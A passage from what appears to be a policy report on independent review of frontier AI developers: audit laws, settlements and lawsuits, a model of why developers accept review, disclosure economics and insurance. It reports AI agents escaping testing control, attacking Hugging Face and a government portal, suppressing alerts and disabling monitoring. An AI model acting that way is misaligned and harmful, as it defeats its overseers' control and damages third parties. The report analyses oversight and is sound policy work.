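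The independence rules are broader than those in Illinois. They bar an auditor with any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment, but allow reasonable payment for the audit. Under this wording, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be a serious obstacle to its auditing Anthropic. Auditors also cannot review systems they helped build, or assign anyone who, as the company's employee, had a major role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months.

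The rule on auditors taking jobs with the company they audit is weaker. An earlier version made them wait 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job there days later. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

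An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. The law partly allows for this by requiring auditors to follow recognized standards only where appropriate ones exist. A registry can still expose conflicts of interest before testing methods are settled, but registration could make a poor auditor look trustworthy. The law requires a notice that registration is not an endorsement, which is meant to prevent this.

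Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the laws build the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California revived the audit requirement it dropped from SB 53, registered auditors would already be available.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override much of this legislation. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override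 them.

State politicians have cited the lack of federal rules as a reason to act. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. In a statement from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney likewise described Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

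The Illinois act lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with the act to that extent. To qualify, the federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it does not require developers to report incidents to the government. A federal law with weaker requirements would not qualify either, and developers would have to satisfy both sets of rules. The equivalence clause protects the audit requirement only if Congress leaves state law in place, because a federal statute that expressly overrode the act would also override the clause.

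## Settlements, lawsuits and court orders as a source of outside review

A state can make a company accept an outside auditor without an audit law. A regulator or attorney general can accuse the company of breaking an ordinary law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers, and offer to end the case if the company agrees to regular review. The company avoids a trial and usually admits no wrongdoing. Its promise to hire an assessor or accept a monitor becomes part of a legal order, so if the company breaks it, the enforcer can seek penalties for that alone.

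### Facebook's two orders

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the resulting 2012 order required it to run a privacy program and have an outsider assess the program every two years for 20 years. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first deception, but it could now seek up to $16,000 from Facebook for each violation of the order.

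Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval. PwC had to judge whether the program's controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

While the order was in force, a researcher's personality quiz collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. The researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook knew about this by December 2015, when the *Guardian* reported it. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, and did not flag Cambridge Analytica's use of the data. Journalists and a former employee of the consultancy exposed the full scandal in March 2018.

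PwC checked whether the controls operated as management had described them. Controls can pass such a check and still fail to stop an outside app from sharing data it was allowed to collect. The White House Accord carries the same risk, because its auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended".

In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a stricter order, which a federal court approved in 2020. Facebook still hires and pays the assessor, but the FTC can now remove it. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence, may not rely mainly on management's assertions, and reports every quarter to a new board committee of independent directors. Facebook must also notify the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering that someone has misused the data of 500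 or more users. Its chief executive must personally certify compliance and can face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

The new assessor was more critical. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of violating the stricter order, citing gaps and weaknesses the assessor had found in the privacy program. Meta disputed the accusation. PwC's clean reports had given the FTC no comparable findings to act on, so the 2019 changes seem to have improved the review, though they came only after a scandal.

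An order against an AI developer could use the same terms and require an evaluator to attack each version of the imagined chatbot before release, both with and without its safeguards. A developer that then offered only four days of access through a chat window would break the order. Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator could only complain or leave.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

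In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI without suing it. Both could have objected to OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general secured in return for not objecting. The concessions are in a memorandum with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

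On matters of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and can halt releases. The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe its meetings. The corporation must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources and publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Its leaders must also meet regularly with the attorney general's office.

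None of these commitments requires OpenAI to admit an outside evaluator. The closest is a clause that lets California's attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The attorney general could use it to commission an independent examination of OpenAI's safety practices, but it does not by itself give the experts access to OpenAI's models.

Not For Private Gain argues that the arrangement is not working as intended. According to the report, the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and avoidable, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time, and the report found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. As of September 2026, every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until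 late October to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. The two directors it had added that summer joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The report also describes how OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside testing. Under its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguard tests. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. There, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. California can penalize OpenAI for violating the second framework, but the firmer commitment is in the first, which has less legal force.

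The authors opposed the restructuring, which they call a major loss for the public. Much of their case rests on what OpenAI has not disclosed, but a committee could have staff or receive warnings without announcing either. Kolter testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no resistance. The authors accept this as evidence that the power to halt releases works. They are more persuasive about resources, because a few part-time directors would struggle to check what thousands of agents are doing inside the company, especially if the directors depend on company managers for information. An outside evaluator who reported to the committee would help, and OpenAI's November agreement with Transluce provides for one. But OpenAI accepted that agreement voluntarily,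 so the attorneys general may not be able to enforce it.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four evaluator agreements, California sued OpenAI's corporation and its nonprofit. The suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. The state therefore does not have to prove that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreement.

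California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The complaint also alleges that an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

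Other allegations, which no court has tested, concern the state's own attempt to investigate. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, around the start of October. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said his office was asking about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than already public material, "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

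OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. His complaint about being singled out is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

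California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, develop and test its models safely, and give up any profits from the practices the state objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* adds that the state seeks monitoring systems, secure testing environments, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the total would be $2.5 billion.

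California wants OpenAI to monitor its own agents. Neither Bonta's public account of the requested order nor the press reports on it mention an independent monitor or outside testing. A judge might still appoint someone to check compliance, and the parties could agree on an assessor in a settlement.

The suit could produce evidence even if it never leads to a monitor. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and testimony, might generate a fuller account of what happened. California's lawyers could ask why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June, a question the METR and Redwood investigators had no permission to pursue. But a settlement before trial could leave most of the answers private, unless the state insisted on publication as part of the deal.

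### Florida's motion and the FTC's investigation

Florida has asked for something closer to outside review. It sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and a federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any new model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval" (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

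If the court agreed, an outsider could block a model before OpenAI trained it, a power that no evaluator has under the voluntary agreements. It would be hard to decide who would give the approval and what a model would have to do to earn it. Few accepted standards exist, and a judge may hesitate to halt a company's main work before a trial. The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in late October, mentioned no ruling on the request. OpenAI has said it wants to work with Florida and other states on policies that apply to the whole industry.

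The FTC, which wrote the Facebook orders, confirmed on September 30 that it had opened an inquiry in the summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. The demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which also describes a reported plan to take testimony from top executives.

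By mid-November the FTC had not announced a complaint or a settlement, and Myrow warned that its investigations can take years. The FTC could eventually offer a developer an order like Facebook's, with an assessor whom the agency can remove, but it is uncertain whether it would be willing to. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House task force that Engadget considers more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

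### How lawsuits affect voluntary review

California built part of its case on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. According to the Associated Press, the state points out that OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. The case also gives OpenAI a reason to regret its September promise to disclose misbehavior by its agents even when the significance was uncertain.

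Legal demands can also expose unpublished findings. If a red-teamer writes to a developer that its chatbot's filter misses one virus request in ten, a victim's lawyers can demand the message years later as proof that the developer knew. An evaluator may also have to hand over its own files. METR's files include evidence that developers removed from its public reports, and a promise of confidentiality does not normally excuse anyone from complying with a subpoena. The FTC plans to send demands to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but it has not said whether these will include evaluators.

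A developer can reduce this risk by commissioning fewer reviews or by having its lawyers hire the evaluator. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. The victim could still demand the chatbot's logs, but perhaps not the red-teamer's explanation of which safeguard failed and how the developer could have fixed it.

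Courts do not always accept this arrangement. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm direct an investigation by Mandiant, a security company that already worked for the bank on similar terms. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because Mandiant would have written much the same report for business reasons. The bank had also shared it with regulators, its accountant and about 50 employees. In 2015, a court let the retailer Target withhold most of the material from an investigation that its lawyers had kept separate from the ordinary one.

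A company that wants its report to stay privileged therefore has to keep it from many of the people who could use it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who respond to cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company saw the conclusions, and refused to give regulators written findings. Their evidence comes from companies that outsiders attacked, but a developer whose own agents attacked someone else has even more to fear from a lawsuit.

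Privilege also conflicts with publication, because a company usually loses the protection for whatever it makes public. A developer could commission a frank review through its lawyers and a milder one for publication, and the public would have no way to tell that the first existed. An agreement could guard against this by requiring the developer to tell its public evaluator about every other outside review of the same system, including privileged ones, even if it kept their contents private.

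Lawsuits also give developers reasons to accept review. California faults OpenAI for weak monitoring and missed warnings, so a developer that stopped looking for problems would be easier to accuse of negligence. Pusateri cited the METR and Redwood report in OpenAI's defense, as proof of how seriously the company had taken the incident. OpenAI announced its four new evaluators while California and the FTC were already investigating it, so the threat of litigation did not stop those agreements, though it may have influenced their terms. The restrictions on interviewing staff, publishing what employees said and reporting on internal models resemble what a lawyer preparing for trial would request, although OpenAI has given other reasons for its limits.

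Legislators could reduce the conflict by protecting some evaluations from use in court. Congress did this for hospitals in 2005, when it made their analyses of medical errors privileged if they were prepared for recognized patient safety organizations. Patients' lawyers could still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect an evaluator's analysis but not the logs, test results or training records it drew on. Victims would lose some useful evidence, so the protection would be easier to justify if the developer had to publish the main findings and fix the faults. Otherwise, a developer could use the rule to hide a danger from the people at risk.

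## Why developers accept or refuse review: the cases compared

Developers consider more than the risk of a later lawsuit when someone proposes an outside review. Across the ten cases, the pressure on developers, the benefits to them and the consequences of refusing all varied widely.

| Case | What pushed the developer | What it gained | Depth of access | Who paid | Who controlled publication | Where disputes went | Sanction for refusal |
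|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe harbors and bounties** | Researchers' criticism; once, a US cutoff of a model | Reports of flaws | Mostly a chat window | Developer pays bounties; uninvited testers work unpaid | Developer, in most paid programs | Developer decides | None |
| **Public pledges** | Government requests | Goodwill, perhaps lighter rules | Unspecified | Unspecified | Developer | No outside forum | None |
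| **US and UK institutes** | Government requests, talk of regulation | Security expertise, goodwill | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Taxpayers | Terms mostly secret | Unclear | None |
| **METR's four-company report** | Unclear; rivals also joined | A private report, shared publicity | Internal models and unpublished information | METR's donors | METR, except for companies' unpublished facts | METR and the company | None |
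| **Hugging Face investigation** | A public crisis | An outside account it could cite | Transcripts and staff, but not the main model | METR's donors; OpenAI gave free model use | Investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI and the investigators | None |
| **Anthropic and Accenture** | Anthropic's own plan, alarm at the attack | A quick start, credibility | Promised as employee-like | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | None |
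| **OpenAI's four agreements** | Anthropic's pledge, incidents, the Accord | Expertise, credit under the Accord | Selected models, records and staff | METR and Transluce unpaid; others unclear | Evaluators, within OpenAI's limits | Board committee, for Transluce | None |
| **EU code** | The AI Act | Legal certainty | "Adequate", for example 20 business days | Usually the developer | Developer; the AI Office can demand details | AI Office | Up to 3 percent of turnover, limits on sales |
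| **Illinois audit** | State law | Rules that also bind rivals | Materials needed to check compliance | Developer | Developer, which may redact | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Settlements and orders** | Alleged lawbreaking, or a need for approval | An end to the dispute | Set by the order | The company, at Facebook | Set by the order | Regulator or court | Penalties for breaking the order |

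In the first seven cases, developers could refuse without any legal penalty, yet many accepted. Firmer legal requirements also did not always bring deeper access. METR's researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw records that an Illinois auditor might never request, although either company could have refused them access. One likely reason is that a voluntary agreement can give the developer something in return for deep access, usually a say over what the public reads, whereas legislators have to write terms for every covered company, including unwilling ones.

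### A model of the decision

A simple model separates these influences. A developer accepts a review if

*G* + *pF* > *C* + *qL*

*G* is the commercial and political gain from taking part. OpenAI, for example, says its work with the American and British institutes has led to stronger safeguards and wider adoption of AI. *p* is the chance of a penalty for refusing, and *F* is the size of that penalty. *C* is the burden of the review, including staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. *q* is the chance that the evaluator finds something damaging, and *L* is what the developer loses if the finding becomes public.

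The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented to show how the parts interact.

| | Reasons to accept | Reasons to refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting position** | 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | 8 + 0.3 × 100 = 38 | Refuses |
| **A redaction right halves *L*** | 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | 8 + 0.3 × 50 = 23 | Accepts |
| **The chance of a penalty rises to 0.3** | 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 | 8 + 0.3 × 100 = 38 | Accepts |

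Either a redaction right or a higher chance of a penalty leads the developer to accept review, but only the higher chance of a penalty keeps the findings public. The redaction right is easier to arrange because the two parties can write it into a contract, whereas a credible penalty requires a legislature or a regulator. This helps explain why redaction rights appear in nearly all the voluntary agreements.

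The developer in this example would accept review once *L* fell below about $73 million, which a narrower redaction right than the one in the table would achieve. An evaluator that gives up half the value of its findings therefore concedes more than necessary. Without any redaction, the developer would accept only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 18 percent.

The size of the penalty matters as much as its likelihood. If *F* were $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation, the developer would refuse review even if it were certain to pay the penalty, because its reasons to accept would total only 21. If *F* were $600 million, the most the EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the developer would accept if its chance of paying the penalty were just over 3 percent.

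A redaction right can also reduce *G*, because customers and officials may give less credit for an incomplete review. With *L* halved, the developer would still accept if its gain fell from $20 million to $14 million, but not if it fell to $12 million. Redaction can therefore make review attractive to a developer only if its audience gives a redacted report most of the credit it would give a complete one. Readers can more easily withhold that credit if the report states that the redactions affected its conclusions.

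The public's loss from redaction is harder to estimate. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing a system of AI audits, describes mixed evidence from food inspections. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when their inspection results had to be public, but others found similar schemes ineffective. The paper also argues that publication lets outsiders check the auditor's work, a benefit that does not depend on customers reading the reports. Outsiders can do little of this checking if the evidence is redacted and only the verdict remains.

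In the model, *L* is a loss that the review causes, but some flaws would come to light anyway. If criminals would have found the ChatGPT Agent flaws a month later, CAISI's discovery saved OpenAI money. A developer should therefore count only the extra harm from learning about a flaw through an evaluator, minus the benefit of fixing it early. This helps explain why OpenAI invited METR to investigate after the Hugging Face attack. The public already knew the worst fact, so the investigators could add relatively little to *L*, and OpenAI had much to gain from an outside account.

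Testing can also go wrong in ways that raise *C*. OpenAI's models exceeded their limits in outside cyber tests, so a developer that lends out a model without safeguards now has to consider that it may be held responsible for someone else's mistake in containing it.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to accept the terms. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. An evaluator with that much outside funding can turn down a contract that would damage its reputation. Developers will find it easier to get favorable terms from an evaluator that depends on each contract for income, because it probably cannot refuse.

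### Why silence does not always count as bad news

Two economics papers give a reason to expect developers to volunteer for review even without a penalty for refusing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both consider sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, for example because buyers can check what he tells them.

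Suppose five developers have chatbots that deserve safety grades from 1 to 5. Each developer knows its own grade and can prove it by publishing an outside review. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every chatbot is average, a 3. This hurts the developers with a 4 and a 5, so they publish. Customers now know that the remaining developers have a 1, 2 or 3, and assume a 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes as well. Customers then assume a 1.5 for the last two, so the developer with a 2 publishes. The developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, but customers can infer its grade because it is the only one that hasn't published.

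Sophisticated customers would anticipate this and assume the worst about any seller who stayed silent, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the seller has withheld something. Outside review of AI often fails to meet either condition.

The first factor is cost. If each grade in customers' estimation is worth $10 million to a developer and a review costs $8 million, the developers with a 5, 4 and 3 still publish. The one with a 2 does not, because raising customers' estimate from 1.5 to 2 would bring in only $5 million. Customers can no longer tell the two silent developers apart, so the worst one looks better than it is. If the review cost $12 million, the developer with a 3 would also stay silent, raising the worst developer's apparent grade further.

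Customers cannot tell what a developer has withheld when the terms of a review are obscure. Any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have left after reading its private report without the public knowing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, while another respondent said it preferred not to name the organizations it used. A customer could not check whether the unnamed organizations were independent or what they had been allowed to test. When developers can claim outside testing without giving details, a weak review can earn them nearly as much credit as a demanding one.

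People may also draw the wrong conclusion even when the conditions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a disclosure game in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or hid it. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. Disclosure was free and lying was impossible, so in theory the first player should have shown every number except perhaps a 1.

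About 95 percent of the players who drew a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those who drew a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 paid better on average because the second players guessed too high. They correctly expected almost nobody to reveal a 1, but they underestimated how often players revealed a 2 or 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or 3.

Each participant played 45 rounds, but experience alone did not correct the mistake. Behavior matched the theory only in the version where players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. In another version, players learned late in the session how often people revealed each number, and many still guessed too high.

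Users of an unreviewed chatbot rarely get such clear feedback, since most will never find out whether it would have given someone a virus protocol. Film audiences seem to make a similar mistake. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that when studios keep a movie from critics until it opens, audiences do not fully allow for the likelihood that it is worse. Large corporate buyers may be more suspicious than moviegoers, but they cannot easily check the unpublished evidence either.

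Earlier research that Jin and colleagues review suggests more reasons for silence. A seller may avoid collecting information so that nobody can later ask for it. For example, a developer that never lets anyone test a helpful-only version can truthfully say that it knows of no outside findings about that version. A seller with good news may also keep quiet because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later. This is a serious worry for a developer that expects its next model to be more dangerous. It might agree more readily to a single review of today's model if the contract did not imply that the next one would be reviewed too.

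### Which developers volunteer

A developer with little to hide risks less by accepting review, so a voluntary system tends to attract the safer companies. In the model's starting position, a developer accepts only if it thinks the chance of a damaging finding is below 22 percent.

Suppose ten developers differ only in the chance that a review would find something damaging, which rises in steps of 5 percentage points from 5 percent at the safest to 50 percent at the least safe. If only the four safest accept, evaluators would find something damaging at an average of one in eight of the developers they review. If all ten accepted, the average would be more than one in four. A reader who took the published reviews as representative of the industry would think it less than half as risky as it was, even if every review were honest.

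Halving *L* or tripling the chance of a penalty would bring in eight of the ten companies. The other two, which an outsider would most want to examine, would join only under even more pressure or even weaker terms. An industry average from voluntary reviews should therefore come with a list of the companies that evaluators invited and those that declined.

The cases do not fit this pattern neatly. OpenAI admitted investigators just after its most embarrassing incident, and Meta refused to sign the EU code but took part in METR's review. A developer can misjudge its own risks, or accept review because it needs political goodwill. Companies also differ in how much they can lose. A firm about to sell shares may fear publicity more than a safer competitor does, or it may want a favorable report to show investors. Whether a developer accepts review is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is.

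### What a rival's decision changes

A developer weighing a review also watches its competitors. Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators employee-like access on the same day Amodei made his own pledge, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI was under other pressures at the time, so the timing alone does not show how much the rivalry mattered. ITPro wrote that OpenAI had admitted that political pressure forced it to act in November. But in the statement ITPro quoted, OpenAI said only that the new agreements "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord.

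A rival's decision to accept review can lead a developer to accept too. Suppose the developer in the model would lose $15 million in business if its main competitor accepted a review and it did not. That raises the total in favor of accepting from $30 million to $45 million, which exceeds the $38 million against. A joint review like METR's could also reduce *L*.

One company's acceptance can also weaken its competitors' incentive to accept. If legislators see the company's review and decide that the industry can regulate itself, competitors face less risk of a penalty even if they haven't been reviewed. In the model, the case for accepting would fall from 30 to 20 if *p* fell to zero. The first company to accept may also get most of the good publicity, which leaves a smaller *G* for those that follow.

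Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, model several parties who decide what evidence to reveal to the same audience. Under some conditions, disclosure by one party encourages the others to disclose if hiding evidence is costly, but discourages them if disclosing it is costly. In the second case, the audience can be worse off with more potential sources of information.

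The theory fits AI developers only loosely, because much of what a review reveals concerns one company's own systems. It applies better to questions that developers share, such as whether AI agents can evade the monitoring methods most companies use. If one developer has paid for a study of that question, another may decide not to pay for its own. A penalty for refusing review could instead make each developer more likely to accept when others do, and the penalty would then have a larger effect than its size suggests.

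When the law requires review, developers have much less need to guess what their competitors will do. CNBC reported that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, provides for government-licensed organizations that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that he had met one of the bill's sponsors to support this provision. A developer that supports such a law may want its competitors tested too, or may hope that a federal law will be milder than the state laws it displaces.

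### Insurers, corporate customers and government buyers

An insurer can penalize a developer that will not let anyone test its systems by refusing to cover it, which requires no new law. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often simulate how often an AI system makes errors to decide whether to offer a policy, which amounts to a "de facto audit". Buying a policy can then reassure investors and regulators, because an outsider has assessed the risk and staked its own money on that assessment.

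For the largest developers, however, the available policies are too small to be much of an incentive. Munich Re, one of the insurers that sell them, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo said that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of coverage, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". If a developer saw a 2 percent chance each year of a loss of $50 million or more, a $50 million policy would be worth about $1 million a year before subtracting the premium, and adding that amount to *G* would rarely change a decision.

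Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers also worry about many smaller losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article from April 2026. They cannot price the risk of a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims from the businesses that rely on it.

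Insurance may have more influence on developers through their customers. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
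- Form CG 35 08 applies the exclusion to coverage for a company's products and completed work.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that Berkley has an exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing gives an insurer the option of using an exclusion, so the number does not measure how many customers have lost coverage. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had requested.

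Suppose a hardware store uses the imagined chatbot to advise customers, and the chatbot tells one of them to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. If the store's policy includes CG 40 47, the store itself may have to pay for the injury. That gives the store a reason to ask the developer for an outside evaluation before it signs a contract, or for a promise to cover such losses.

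Insurance policies written specifically for AI can make the customer even more demanding. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the developer replaced the chatbot with a new version, the store's policy might still cover only the old one. The store would therefore want notice of any change and, ideally, a new evaluation. A large retailer might get such terms, but a single store would probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

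Insurers' questions can also make developers more careful about what they say about their systems. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, reports that underwriters now ask for evaluation results and model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models). Insurers can treat what a company disclosed in its application as a guarantee and deny a claim if the disclosure proves wrong. A developer that calls its chatbot secure after a four-day test through a chat window would be taking that risk. But the risk also gives developers a reason to submit as few results as the insurer will accept.

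Government buyers could have a larger effect, since they can make testing a condition of a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strongest requirements for health and defense, and that they require developers to hold explicit insurance for AI-related risks. In the model's starting position, an extra $10 million in profit from such a contract would raise the case for accepting to 40, enough for the developer to accept even without a redaction right or a fine.

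A government can also use its buying power for other aims, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, so a developer may gain little from a general record of cooperating with testers. A written audit condition would give developers a stronger reason to accept testing, because they could see in advance what they would gain from it.

### Who hears a finding and what they can do about it

The effect of a finding also depends on its forum, the setting in which the evaluator delivers it. A developer may accept a thorough review if only its engineers will hear the results, but refuse the same review if a regulator will hear them.

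| Forum | Who hears the finding | How fast | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's staff** | Safety and security teams | Often the same day | Repairs within their authority |
| **Board committee** | Directors | Whenever the committee takes it up | At OpenAI, safeguards or a halt to a release |
| **Government institute** | Its own testers, sometimes other agencies | During the test | Nothing |
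| **EU AI Office** | Regulatory staff | Within five days of the developer learning of its model's role in a serious cybersecurity breach; other findings more slowly | Documents, corrections, fines, limits on sales |
| **Illinois authorities** | Attorney general and emergency agency | Within 72 hours for a critical incident; yearly for an audit | Nothing directly; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
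| **Court** | Judge and lawyers, often the public | Months or years | Evidence, penalties, changes in conduct |
| **Public report** | Anyone | About nine weeks after METR's four-company assessment | Nothing |

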